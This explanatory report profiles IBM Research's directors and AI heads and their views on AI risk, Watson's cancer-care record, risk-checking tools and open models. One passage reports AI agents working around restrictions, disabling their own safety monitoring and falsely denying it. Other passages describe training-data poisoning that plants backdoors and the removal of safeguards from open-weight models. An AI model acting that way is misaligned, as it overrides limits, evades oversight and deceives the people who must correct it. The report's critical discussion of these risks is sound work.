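# The directors and AI research heads of IBM Research, and their views on AI risk, open models and regulation

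## Who has led IBM Research and its AI work since 2007

IBM Research, the corporate laboratory of the American computer company IBM, dates from the mid-1940s and has about 3,000 researchers at a dozen or so sites on six continents. The Director of IBM Research runs the whole laboratory. According to RPI's *Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute Welcomes IBM’s Dr. Darío Gil to Its Board* (2024), the director's job in January 2024 included setting strategy for AI, semiconductors, quantum computing, exploratory science and hybrid cloud (software that runs partly in a customer's own data centre and partly on rented machines). The head of AI research is a vice president who works under the director and is responsible only for the AI work. The exact title has changed over the years. At one point the AI team had more than 750 scientists and engineers, about a quarter of the laboratory.

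Watson is the question-answering system that won the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and IBM later used the name as a brand for its AI products. Granite is IBM's family of open-weight language models, meaning that anyone can download their parameters (the numbers a model acquires in training) and run or modify the models.

### The four directors

| Director | Took office | Field and previous post | Next post |
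|---|---|---|---|
| John Kelly III | July 2007 | Semiconductors; senior vice president for technology and intellectual property | Senior vice president over Research and several software businesses, January 2015 |
| Arvind Krishna | January 2015 | Electrical engineering and databases; general manager of hardware development and manufacturing | Senior vice president for cloud and cognitive software; chief executive from April 2020 |
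| Darío Gil | About 2019 | Electrical engineering and computer science; chief operating officer of Research and vice president for AI and quantum computing | Under secretary at the US Department of Energy, September 2025 |
| Jay Gambetta | 1 October 2025 | Physics; vice president of IBM Quantum | In office in late 2026 |

Kelly took over from Paul Horn, a physicist who had run the laboratory since 1996 and was leaving for New York University. Softpedia reported that Horn stayed until September 2007 to ease the transition. Kelly had a doctorate in materials engineering, had joined IBM in 1980 and had spent most of his career developing and manufacturing chips. As director he opened four new laboratories, including IBM's first in Africa, South America and Australia. He also supported the Watson project and, according to UC San Diego's *Dr. John E. Kelly III*, led the negotiations that moved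 IBM's chip manufacturing to GlobalFoundries.

Kelly recalled in 2024 that one of his teams had built Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but the dates do not fit. Softpedia lists Deep Blue among the achievements of Horn's directorship. According to UC San Diego, Kelly became head of IBM's semiconductor development centre in 1990, held management posts in IBM's businesses from 1994 to 2000, and joined the research division only in 2007. Watson's victory did happen while he led the division.

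Krishna, the eleventh director, came from the product side of the company. He had joined IBM in 1990, and the University of Illinois' *Arvind Krishna* describes his work in security software, databases and corporate acquisitions before he ran hardware development and manufacturing. His hardware team produced the Power8 processor. He had also held technical posts in Research, but he was known for products that IBM sold.

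Gil likely became director around early 2019. RPI introduced him in January 2024 as the twelfth director in the laboratory's 78-year history. An earlier biography on nanoHUB, a website for nanotechnology researchers, describes him as the twelfth director in a 74-year history, so he was in office by about 2019 or the start of 2020. His previous job had included AI, and IBM appointed a new head of AI research in early 2019, which suggests he moved at about that time. He has a doctorate in electrical engineering and computer science from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

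Gambetta is a quantum physicist with a doctorate from Griffith University in Australia. He had been at IBM for nearly 15 years when he became director, according to Government Technology's *IBM Names Jay Gambetta as Director of IBM Research*. His official IBM biography, *Dr. Jay M. Gambetta*, credits him with leading the work on the first quantum computer that outsiders could use over the internet, and on Qiskit, a widely used open-source toolkit for programming quantum computers. His responsibilities now include AI, but his published record is in quantum computing. Of the four men, only Gil had run AI research before becoming director.

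### Who the directors answered to

The director of IBM Research was not necessarily the person in charge of it. IBM's chief executive, Ginni Rometty, reorganised the company in January 2015, and *IBM Reorganizes To Reflect Its New Business Machine* (Morgan, 2015) describes her memo to staff. Krishna became director, and Kelly, the previous director, became senior vice president for "solutions portfolio and research". Krishna reported to Kelly, as did the heads of IBM's analytics, commerce, security, healthcare and Watson businesses.

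Kelly remained responsible for IBM Research after the changeover. A set of executive biographies from February 2015 lists Research in his portfolio, along with Watson and the company's patents (IBM, 2015). UC San Diego's biography of him, dated April 2016, still lists it there. By then his title had become Senior Vice President, Cognitive Solutions and IBM Research. "Cognitive computing" was IBM's name in the 2010s for systems that learn from data and advise people. So when Kelly spoke about AI in those years, he was no longer the director of Research, but he outranked the director.

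Krishna then moved into much the same position. When IBM announced in January 2020 that he would be its next chief executive, he was senior vice president for cloud and cognitive software, and his responsibilities included IBM Research, according to DBTA's *Arvind Krishna to Succeed Ginni Rometty as CEO of IBM* (2020). Gil was director by then, or was about to be. Kelly no longer oversaw Research. In a later biography, Argonne National Laboratory describes him as an executive vice president who oversaw intellectual property, security and outside partnerships, and led Watson Health, IBM's health care business.

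Gambetta's position is simpler because he reports directly to the chief executive, Krishna. When Krishna held the same post, he reported to someone below the chief executive.

### The head of AI research

The AI post is harder to follow because IBM has changed the role for nearly every holder. In the mid-2010s Guruduth Banavar was vice president and chief science officer for cognitive computing. According to Chineasy's *Guru Banavar*, his task was to create the next generation of AI systems "in the Watson family". He had earlier directed IBM's research laboratory in India and worked with clients on projects such as a city operations centre for Rio de Janeiro.

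Before he became director, Gil led AI and quantum computing together as a vice president. He was also the laboratory's chief operating officer. According to nanoHUB's biography, he kept "broad responsibilities" in both fields across IBM after his promotion, so the roles of director and head of AI were probably less separate under Gil than under Krishna.

Sriram Raghavan came next, as Vice President, IBM Research AI. In early 2019, Mohapatra reported in the Indian newspaper Business Standard that IBM had "recently" appointed him (*This techie holds the key to IBM's huge bet*). Like Banavar, he had led the Indian laboratory. His fields were natural language processing (getting computers to handle human language) and data management.

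Raghavan, who worked under the director, was responsible for AI work at all thirteen of IBM's research laboratories, setting the scientific agenda and overseeing the people who carried it out, according to MIT Club of Northern California's *Sriram Raghavan*. The size of his team varies with the date of the biography. MIT Technology Review's *Sriram Raghavan*, from 2023, lists more than 600 scientists and engineers, while MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's *Sriram Raghavan* lists more than 750. The latter also describes him as responsible for moving technology from the laboratory to IBM's software business, so a good part of his job involved the product divisions.

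Sustainability Magazine (2025) still listed Sriram Raghavan as vice president of AI research in August 2025. His current IBM biography, *Sriram Raghavan*, describes that post in the past tense. He is now general manager of IBM Software in India and of the Software Innovation Lab, a global group that works with IBM Research to turn its results into products. It is unclear who took over his old job, or whether IBM kept it as a single job.

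David Cox is the closest to a successor to Raghavan, though his role is narrower. Cox is a computational neuroscientist who taught at Harvard before he joined IBM. While Raghavan ran the whole AI portfolio, from basic theory to the handover of finished software, Cox was vice president for AI models, "responsible for the development and training of IBM's large language models", according to IBM Research's *David D. Cox*. Cox is therefore the better source on Granite.

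His title has since changed to Vice President, AI Foundations. MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab's *David Cox* describes the new job as leading "the innovation agenda for foundation models", which are large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many uses. IBM Research's *IBM charts a new research path with MIT*, an interview from the spring of 2026, introduces him as the head of IBM's language model research. MIT Technology Review's *David Cox* gives him a broader role than the laboratory does, leading "IBM's AI strategy", but it is a conference biography, and these tend to overstate people's roles.

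Priya Nagpurkar is vice president for hybrid cloud and AI platform research. Her team has worked on PyTorch and vLLM, two open-source tools for building and running models, according to MeriTalk's *Priya Nagpurkar*. Granite is only part of what IBM offers customers. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in May 2026 that the company was presenting itself more as an integrator of AI systems than as a builder of foundation models, and was stressing its partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI.

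Ruchir Puri, the chief scientist of IBM Research, is best understood as a senior scientific voice for the laboratory, and there is no clear sign that the AI teams report to him. He is an IBM Fellow, the company's highest technical rank. *Foreign Press in Conversation with IBM Chief Scientist Dr. Ruchir Puri*, from Foreign Press USA, gives his other title as vice president for corporate technology and the technical community, so his duties extend well beyond AI to IBM's technical staff as a whole. The outside directory labindex credits him with leading the laboratory's research direction, but IBM's biography of Gambetta assigns that role to the director.

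### The handover of 2025

Gil's departure took most of a year. In January 2025 President Donald Trump announced he had chosen Gil as under secretary for science at the Department of Energy. Gil gave up the chair of the National Science Board, which oversees a large federal funder of research, but kept his job at IBM. On 10 April he appeared before the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee, which then approved his nomination and sent it to the full Senate.

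The nomination stalled there. McKenzie (2025), in *Senate Confirms Slate of Stalled Science Nominees*, attributed the delay to fighting in the Senate that held up many of Trump's nominees, and does not suggest that anyone objected to Gil in particular. The Energy Sciences Coalition, a group that lobbies for the department's research, wrote to Senate leaders to ask for a vote "as soon as possible". In September the Republican majority changed the rules so that the Senate could confirm some nominees in batches. On 18 September the Senate approved nearly 50 nominees, including Gil, in a single vote. The vote was 51 to 47 along party lines, so it is little evidence of what senators thought of Gil himself.

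For about eight months, Gil was both the director of IBM Research and a nominee for federal office. He held both roles whenever he spoke publicly during that time, most importantly at the April hearing.

He took the oath on 26 September. Four days later Krishna, the chief executive, wrote to all IBM staff that Gambetta would become director on 1 October, "reporting to me". In the message, which IBM published as Krishna (2025), *IBM Names New Director of IBM Research*, Krishna called Research the company's "compass", a guide for IBM and its clients to where technology is heading. He wrote that to succeed, the laboratory must be useful to the company and its customers, and "not only to science". He listed its subjects as AI, semiconductors, hybrid cloud, quantum computing and the mathematics of computing, and also allowed for work on "the broader frontier of technology".

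AI comes first in that list, but Krishna's case for Gambetta was almost entirely about quantum computing: ten years of turning basic physics into machines, software and services that clients already use. He praised Gil, not Gambetta, as "a passionate advocate for AI". This suggests that Krishna chose Gambetta for his record of putting research into practical use, and that AI policy played little part in the choice. Krishna did not mention the risks of AI or regulation in the message.

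### Changes in 2026

In Gambetta's first year, IBM and MIT added quantum computing to the work of their joint AI laboratory. IBM had founded it as the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab in 2017, committing $240 million over ten years. In April 2026 the partners renamed it the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab, with a focus on AI, algorithms and quantum computing. By then, according to the joint announcement published by MIT, the laboratory had funded more than 210 projects, leading to over 1,500 peer-reviewed articles.

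Gambetta, the director of IBM Research, chairs the renamed laboratory for IBM, a role Raghavan previously held as vice president and head of AI research. Cox and Aude Oliva, a senior research scientist at MIT, still run the laboratory day to day as co-directors.

The other change was IBM's purchase of HRL Laboratories in Malibu, California, which began as the research arm of Hughes Aircraft and later belonged jointly to Boeing and General Motors. HRL works on sensors, electronics, materials and silicon-spin qubits. A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit, and IBM's own machines use a different type, made from superconducting circuits. IBM announced the agreement on 23 July (IBM, 2026) and reported on 26 August that the purchase was complete, without disclosing the price (IBM, 2026).

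It is unclear whether HRL reports to Gambetta. He spoke for IBM when it announced the deal, which suggests that Research will have considerable influence over what HRL does. But HRL had its own president and chief executive, Rob Vasquez, and IBM did not explain in either announcement where he would fit. IBM also does not automatically place all its quantum work under the director. It is setting up Anderon, the quantum chip factory it announced in May 2026, as a standalone company.

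## What they have said about the risks of AI

### Kelly's case that AI only advises

In the mid-2010s IBM's senior researchers argued that public fear of AI rested largely on a misunderstanding. John Kelly made this argument in *Computing, Cognition, and the Future of Knowing*, an essay for the Computing Research Association, which represents computing departments and laboratories in North America. The essay is undated, but Kelly mentions the April 2015 launch of Watson Health, so he wrote it as the senior vice president over Research, after Krishna had succeeded him as director.

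Kelly defines cognitive computing as systems that "learn at scale, reason with purpose, and naturally interact with humans". He contrasts them with older, deterministic computers, which followed a programmer's instructions to a definite answer. Cognitive systems are probabilistic, so they produce hypotheses or recommendations, which may be wrong.

Kelly claims that none of this involves "sentience or autonomy on the part of machines". The systems extend a person's ability to understand a problem and act on it, which he calls "augmented intelligence". The machine contributes data analysis and statistical reasoning, while people contribute goals, common sense and ethical values. Such a machine has no aims of its own that could conflict with ours. Kelly concludes that the controversy over AI is the latest round of an old debate between "those who believe in progress and those who fear it". He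 expects work to change, but sees no reason to think people will adapt less well than they did to earlier technologies.

The weakest part of Kelly's argument is his claim about autonomy. It fairly described Watson, which gave answers that a person could accept or reject. But his conclusion depends on later systems staying that way, and he gives no reason why they would. He also writes that among scientists "the verdict is in", but the agreement he describes is only that AI is worth pursuing and that people should develop it responsibly. Many people who worry about AI would accept both points.

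IBM published a set of principles for AI in January 2017, after its chief executive, Ginni Rometty, spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos. According to IT World Canada's *IBM CEO assures us that AI won't attain consciousness*, IBM predicted that cognitive systems "will not realistically attain consciousness or independent agency".

### Banavar on trust

Guruduth Banavar took the technical problems more seriously. He published *Learning to trust artificial intelligence systems* in September 2016, when he was chief science officer for cognitive computing and Krishna was director. Banavar warned that bias can enter a system through its training data or algorithms, and he wanted every AI system to come with a second system that explains its recommendations. He also warned that a system combining data from previously separate sources might show "emergent behaviors" that nobody designed. For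 that reason he wanted testing to continue after release, with people overseeing it.

Banavar admitted that it was "not yet clear what values machines should use". He described two ways to put values into a machine. Engineers can write fixed rules, which give them tight control but cope badly with uncertainty. Alternatively, the system can infer people's values from their behaviour. This is more flexible, but the system may misread the behaviour or learn from skewed examples. Banavar proposed combining the two in an "ethics module" for each profession. A medical system, for example, would start from doctors' written code of ethics and adjust as it observed good practice. He reported no test of this design idea.

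Banavar was much more dismissive of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he listed among the myths about AI. He defined it as an autonomous, self-aware system with every human ability, including consciousness, and called the science behind it "supremely early". That definition makes AGI easy to dismiss, but a system doesn't need to be conscious to do serious damage while pursuing a goal. He thought the risks of AI were manageable and that stifling the technology would be a far greater risk.

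In an early 2017 article, Banavar said that besides use cases, his team was now looking at "misuse" cases, or ways people might abuse a system.

### The dispute over an AI "overlord"

David Kenny, IBM's senior vice president for Watson and Cloud, made a blunter version of the argument in an open letter to Congress before a briefing there in June 2017. Kenny ran a product business and did not head Research. He rejected the views of "fearful prophets" who foresaw mass unemployment or an AI "overlord" that controls humanity. Like Banavar, he thought the real danger was holding the technology back.

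Gizmodo's *IBM Is Clueless About AI Risks* collected the responses. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that the people worried about advanced AI included Alan Turing and Marvin Minsky, two founders of the field. He compared such people to nuclear engineers who study meltdowns to prevent them. Kenny had claimed that critical decisions would always need human judgement. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of a centre for the study of existential risk at Cambridge, replied that this would be true "if things go well", but that someone had to do the hard work of making increasingly autonomous systems stop and hand control back. Francesca Rossi of the University of Padova, who also worked for IBM Research, defended Kenny and called many of the fears unfounded.

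Later events support Tallinn's view. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. The same month, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that in two cases OpenAI's agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so.

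In these cases, the agents chose steps that nobody had authorised, which is autonomy in the sense that matters for safety. IBM's 2017 prediction about "independent agency" now looks wrong, though the cases are no evidence of consciousness. People had set the overall tasks, and Anthropic called the impact of its own incidents minimal.

### The dangers Kelly did name

Kelly was less reassuring when an interviewer pressed him at the Techonomy conference in November 2017, while he was still the senior vice president above the director of Research. Worth's *IBM's John Kelly on AI, Cognitive Computing & Security* is the transcript. Kelly said AI systems are "as dumb as a rock until you give them data", so biased data produces biased decisions. He thought everyone had a right to know where AI was in use and how its makers had trained it.

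He also warned about tampering. An attacker has to change an ordinary program's code to corrupt it, but slight changes to the training data may be enough to corrupt a learning system. The system can then learn to do something quite different from what its owner intended.

Research from 2026 supports Kelly. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke and colleagues, November 2026) found that adding clean, contrasting data to poisoned data that had little effect by itself could give small models a backdoor, a behaviour that stays dormant until a particular trigger sets it off. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, October 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misbehave. Kelly's remedy of protecting the integrity and source of the data still looks sensible, but inspecting the data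 is not enough.

Kelly's most dramatic warning was about cyberattacks. He expected malicious software that would enter a network, learn what was attacking it and change itself in response, and he thought only smarter AI could stop it. Security would become "an AI versus AI war". This is hard to reconcile with the principles on independent agency that IBM had published that January, because software that adapts by itself to defeat its opponents has a good deal of independent agency, whoever released it.

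### Watson in cancer care

At the same event Kelly cited Watson's work in cancer medicine as a model of transparency. He said IBM had trained Watson for five years with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, on all of the hospital's data. Watson would read a patient's records and the medical literature and then recommend a treatment. Kelly said it was "not a black box", because any doctor could click through the whole decision tree to see how it reached its recommendation.

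The interviewer asked about a failed project at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. "I don't think we've had real problems," Kelly replied. He suggested that the doctors who learned nothing from Watson were the best in their field, the one-third who already made good decisions. The physician Eric Topol then asked from the audience why IBM's advertising went beyond its published evidence. Kelly answered that 37 papers were in peer review. In one study of 1,000 patients, he said, Watson had agreed with the doctors 98 or 99% of the time, and in 30% of cases it had found further options they considered worth acting on.

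The MD Anderson project is weaker evidence against Kelly than it first appears. The system was meant to help doctors choose care and find clinical trials for patients with leukaemia and lung cancer, according to ITPro's *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* (2017). The hospital spent $62.1 million on it and then abandoned it. But the auditors mainly found that MD Anderson had skirted the university's purchasing rules, according to The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin's abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn't follow standard procedures* (2017). That is a fault in the customer's management and is little evidence about the quality of Watson's advice. The university also remained open to working with IBM in the future, according to Xconomy's *UT's Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project*.

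In June and July 2017 Andrew Norden, then deputy health chief at Watson Health, gave two presentations that sharply criticised Watson for Oncology, which IBM built with Memorial Sloan Kettering. The medical news site STAT obtained the slides a year later. They described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations", and Gizmodo Australia reported that Watson Health's management had received the slides. Nextgov's *IBM Watson AI Recommended Unsafe Cancer Treatments* (2018) describes one example, in which Watson recommended that a man with severe bleeding be given a drug that can cause fatal bleeding. IBM still called the programme a success and said it had helped in the care of 84,000 patients.

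The slides also contradict what Kelly said about the training. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, STAT report finds*, they blamed IBM's engineers and Memorial Sloan Kettering for training Watson on a few hypothetical cases instead of real patient data. The recommended treatments came from a handful of specialists. An earlier STAT investigation, published in Scientific American as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, likewise found that Watson's advice came entirely from human trainers and not from its own analysis of the data. A doctor could open the supporting articles and still not learn that a few specialists in New York had in effect chosen the treatment.

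There is no evidence that Kelly had seen the slides when he spoke. But Watson Health was part of his portfolio, and he told the audience that he knew "all of those cases". His assurance was wrong about the quality of the training data, which he had just called essential.

More than a dozen partners and clients had dropped or scaled back their Watson cancer projects by 2018, according to MM+M, a medical marketing trade publication. Watson Health brought in nearly $1 billion in revenue but made no profit, and IBM sold most of it in 2022. The slides are better evidence about safety than the sale is, because an unprofitable product can still give sound advice.

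### From the Rome Call to regulation

On 28 February 2020 Kelly, by then an executive vice president, signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics on IBM's behalf. The Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican institute, sponsored it, and Microsoft, the Italian government and the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization also signed. The document commits its signatories to six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy.

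Kelly said in a statement in *The Call for AI Ethics was signed in Rome* (Rome Call for AI Ethics, 2022) that AI could make the world healthier and more prosperous, "but only if it is shaped at the outset by ...". This made human values a condition that developers had to meet, whereas his earlier essay had treated them as something people would naturally bring to the machine.

However, Kahn (2020), in *In A.I., what would Jesus do?*, noted that the Rome Call has no means of enforcement and doesn't specify to whom AI systems should be explainable. Kelly told the audience in Rome that IBM doesn't "simply hand over our technology to anyone who will pay for it", but Kahn pointed out that neither IBM nor Microsoft had said whether it would police what customers ran on its cloud services.

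Kelly retired later that year and was speaking only for himself when his old college interviewed him in 2024 (Perry, *John Kelly III '76, physics*). He still preferred the term "augmented intelligence", but he now said that ensuring AI is "used constructively and not destructively" required both ethical principles and "targeted government regulations".

### Raghavan's account: each generation adds risks

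In a talk at the University of Notre Dame in about October 2025, Sriram Raghavan, IBM's vice president of AI research, dropped the claim that AI only advises. In the talk, recorded as ThinkND's *RISE AI, Part 7*, he described the risks of AI as layered, with each new kind of system keeping the old problems and adding its own.

| Kind of system | Risks it adds |
|---|---|
| Traditional machine learning | Unfair results, vulnerability to deliberately misleading inputs, decisions that nobody can explain |
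| Generative AI | Hallucination (confident false statements), answers that stray from their sources, training data of unknown origin |
| Agents | Wrong or unauthorised use of tools, confusion between a person's actions and an agent's, leaks to other agents |

Raghavan has given examples of the risks from AI agents. An agent might query a company's database so often that it disables the database, much as an outside attacker would. It might pass confidential information to another agent beyond the company's control. It might also inherit all of an employee's access rights when it needs only a few for one task. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to break its rules, also becomes more dangerous because the model can now change records instead of just producing bad text.

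He agrees with Kelly that these systems are tools, and he objects to treating them as people. He said that developers write prompts that beg the model not to hallucinate, and that "this is not engineering". His team built a toolkit, Mellea, that breaks a long prompt into small steps and moves rules and simple checks into ordinary code. He reported that an internal compliance agent running on a small model was only 33% accurate with one huge prompt, but matched a much larger model after the rewrite. He added that such methods reduce a model's unpredictability without removing it.

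### From intended use to checks

Raghavan advises starting from what the system is for, because a medical adviser and a tool that recommends suits have very different risks. IBM's catalogue for this purpose, the AI Risk Atlas, sorts risks by where they arise: in the input, during inference (while the model is running), in the output, or outside the technology (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, *AI Risk Atlas*, 2025). Each entry explains the risk and why it matters, with a real example where one exists. IBM has since added a category for agents.

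Daly, Rooney and colleagues (2024), in *Usage Governance Advisor*, show how an earlier IBM Research prototype would handle a medical chatbot that assesses patients' symptoms and gives advice:

1. The developers describe the intended use in a few sentences.
2. A language model uses the description to fill in a compliance questionnaire, and the developers check its answers.
3. The software matches the answers to risks in the Atlas and rates each one high, medium or low.
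4. It compares candidate models on tests for those risks and recommends one.
5. It produces a report with suggested safeguards. For the chatbot, one of the listed risks is toxic output.
6. The developers put the safeguards in place and document them, and only then can they mark a risk as resolved.

The human check in the second step is essential. In a trial with 42 invented uses, the language model answered 81% of yes-or-no questions correctly. One of those questions was whether the context includes personal information, so a wrong answer could hide a serious privacy risk. The model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions was 73%, rising to about 92% when users could pick from a short list of suggestions.

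Software can check for the risk of toxic output while a chatbot is running. IBM's Granite Guardian models screen a user's prompt before it reaches the main model, or the reply before it reaches the user, and output "yes" or "no" for whether a given risk is present. The software also calculates the probability that the risk is present. It adds up the probabilities of every form of "yes" among the model's 20 most likely next words or word fragments, does the same for "no", and divides the "yes" total by the sum of the two.

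In *Granite Guardian*, Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024) tested the larger of the first two models on a pool of public datasets. It caught 73.5% of the harmful items, and 78.1% of the items it flagged were harmful. Given one harmful and one harmless item at random, it would rate the harmful one as riskier about 87% of the time. Meta's Llama Guard 2 caught only 62.7% of the harmful items but raised fewer false alarms. Granite Guardian was therefore the better filter for a company whose priority was catching harmful material, though it still let about a quarter through.

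Granite Guardian also did well on an outside test, GuardBench, a set of 40 datasets that researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre built to compare such filters. The four best Granite Guardian models scored 85 or 86%, against 76 to 82% for Nvidia's and Meta's, according to IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*.

The newest version, from April 2026, is better at catching agents' mistakes. In an example Raghavan gave, a user asks an agent to work out a mortgage payment and then mentions an unrelated investment, and the agent puts the investment's figures into the mortgage calculation. The request to the calculator is correctly formatted, so nothing fails and nobody notices. On errors of this kind, the new version scored 0.79 for balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on faulty and sound requests), up from 0.74, according to Ollama's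 *Granite Guardian 4.1*. It would still miss many errors from an agent that makes thousands of requests a day. Its general safety score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, fell slightly, from 0.81 to 0.79.

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) ranks the Atlas among "the most operationally serious" of the published frameworks, but criticises it for grouping risks by stage of development, whereas regulators think in terms of kinds of harm. IBM's tools include the Eticas taxonomy, so this praise is not entirely disinterested. IBM sells governance software built on the Atlas and the filters, which gives it a commercial reason to present AI risks as things a company can list and manage.

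The method has two larger gaps. First, it starts from one company's intended use, so it is poorly suited to the dangers that worried Russell and Tallinn, which come from what a system can do, regardless of its owner's purpose. Second, Granite Guardian's hallucination test for document-based answers checks whether a reply matches the supplied documents, not whether the documents are correct. If a hospital gave the triage chatbot guidance as limited as Watson's training cases, the chatbot's advice could pass that test and still be unsafe.

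## The case they make for open models

Since late 2023 IBM's research heads have argued that the rest of the industry should work in the open, as IBM does with Granite.

### The AI Alliance

IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance on 5 December 2023 to promote open AI development. *Champion for Openness*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, counted 57 founding members. They included the chipmaker AMD, the Linux Foundation, NASA, the physics laboratory CERN, the model-sharing site Hugging Face and many universities (Alsop, 2023, *AI Alliance launches*). Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had their own group, the Frontier Model Forum.

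Futurum Group's *The Push for Open Systems* says the AI Alliance aimed to build tests for AI systems and a catalogue of vetted safety tools, support open foundation models, encourage a wider choice of AI chips, and teach people about AI and its regulation. Sriram Raghavan, then vice president of AI research, said talks had begun that summer. According to ETCentric's *IBM and Meta Debut AI Alliance for Safe Artificial Intelligence*, the founders were responding to a shift towards closed development and to debates about AI risk that might "stifle innovation".

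Darío Gil, the director of IBM Research, gave the main interview at the launch. He said the future of AI would be "built fundamentally on top of the open scientific exchange of ideas" (O'Brien, 2023, *Meta and IBM face off against Google and Microsoft*). He also said an open model was not "locked in a barrel" where nobody knew what it was.

### What is open about Granite

Gil spoke of open science, open source and open technologies together, but a developer can open some parts of its work and keep others closed.

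| What a developer can open | What outsiders gain | What IBM provides for Granite |
|---|---|---|
| Research | They can learn the methods | Details of how IBM trained the models |
| Weights | They can run and modify the model on their own machines | Free downloads |
| Training data | They can look for bias, errors and tampering | Documentation of the data, and the software IBM uses to clean it |
| Licence | They can build products without asking permission | Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use and modification |

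People at IBM differ on what makes a model open. Anthony Annunziata, IBM's director of AI open innovation and a co-chair of the Alliance's steering committee, gave a talk in September 2024. His slides, titled *Open Source AI*, describe a growing agreement that an open-weight model needs a published architecture, trained weights and documentation. He left training data for a broader definition that would take longer to settle.

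David Cox, then vice president for AI models at IBM Research, set a higher standard for openness in *Open Source Wins*, an undated essay that looks ahead to 2026. He criticised "so-called open models" whose developers hid their training data and capped how much revenue a user could earn. He reported that IBM had scored 95% on a Stanford transparency index, 23 points ahead of the runner-up. That score is good evidence of disclosure, but it doesn't measure whether a model is safe. A list of sources shows where IBM got its data, but an outsider would need the data itself to check it for errors.

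### Openness and innovation

Gil told IBM's Think conference in May 2024 that "the future of AI is open — no matter what some say". He argued that no company can shape computing alone and that people innovate best from a shared starting point, according to IBM Research's *The future of AI is open* (2024). Cox compares AI today with software in the 1990s, when Linux and other open software competed with Microsoft and helped shape the internet. Raghavan made a similar argument in an undated interview, All Things Open's *Why small models are making a big impact in AI accessibility*. By then, IBM had given the Linux Foundation three tools, one each for cleaning training data, converting documents into machine-readable form and building AI agents.

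The comparison with Linux is imperfect. A programmer can correct one line of Linux and share the fix with everyone else, but a model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can edit by hand, so outsiders cannot improve it in the same way.

IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat tried to solve this problem with InstructLab, which Gil presented in the same keynote. Contributors supply knowledge and examples of a skill. A "teacher" model turns these into a large set of questions and answers, "critic" models filter out the bad ones, and the "student" model trains on the rest. Gil said IBM had needed 14 rounds of training over nine months to teach Granite to translate COBOL, an old business programming language, into Java. He said that with InstructLab, the team got better results from one round in a week. This is IBM's own account of one task, and the team already knew the task well by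 then.

In his slides, Annunziata also rejected the prediction that open models would be less capable than proprietary ones. He was wrong about that. Openness has helped good models spread, but closed models still led every overall comparison in 2026.

### Inspection and misuse

Gil and Cox argue that people can trust a model more when they can examine it. Gil told businesses in 2024 that before adding their own data to a model, "we've got to know what is in it and how it works". Like Kelly in 2017, Cox worries about poisoned training data. He writes that open development "solves that", because everyone knows what the data was and how the developer obtained it.

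Disclosure makes poisoning harder to hide but does not fully solve the problem, because Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed that harmful data can pass a safety screen.

The larger objection is that people could misuse open models. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, admitted in April 2023 that companies had commercial reasons to oppose open source. But he also expected AI to become "mind-bendingly powerful", and thought it would be too dangerous to publish a system that could, for example, set up its own biological laboratory. David Evan Harris of the University of California, Berkeley, thought existing models were already risky because people could use them to spread disinformation during elections. He compared AI with the atomic bomb, saying scientists had good reason to hesitate before sharing the bomb's details.

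President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI said that releasing a model's weights could bring substantial benefits to innovation, along with security risks "such as the removal of safeguards within the model".

Safeguards can be removed because many are behaviors that a model learns in training, such as refusing to help with a cyberattack. Anyone who has the weights can train the model further until it stops refusing. They can also leave out any separate filter, such as Granite Guardian. A company that runs a closed model on its own computers can watch for abuse and close accounts, but a developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. The UK's AI Security Institute calls this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

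Inspecting a model can reveal a hidden defect, but it does little to prevent misuse, because a model that writes a cyberattack on request may be working exactly as its user wants.

Some developers hardly try to prevent misuse. The safety group SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on offensive hacking tasks and on biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. A more careful developer could release a model that refuses such requests, but could not stop others from removing the refusals.

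### Control by a few companies

Cox writes that AI should not belong to anybody or represent "the values of only one company". Arvind Krishna, a former director of Research who was by then chief executive, made the same case in February 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a strong model that it reportedly trained for about $6 million. Krishna argued in *IBM CEO* (2025) that a "handful of players" must not control AI, and that universities, companies and civil society should build it together.

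In December 2023 Chris Padilla, IBM's head of government affairs, called the warnings from critics of open models "sort of a classic regulatory capture approach", meaning that companies were spreading fear to get rules that would hurt their competitors. He compared the critics to Microsoft, which had spent decades opposing open-source rivals to Windows and Office. IBM's policy staff also opposed a licensing regime for AI, partly because of the burden on open projects.

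Padilla may have been right about his rivals' motives, and Sutskever had partly conceded the point. But Padilla did not address whether people can strip the safeguards from a released model, or what they could do with a much more capable one. His reply also doesn't apply to critics with no closed model to protect, such as Camille Carlton of the Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group, who called it "completely irresponsible" to release these models without guardrails.

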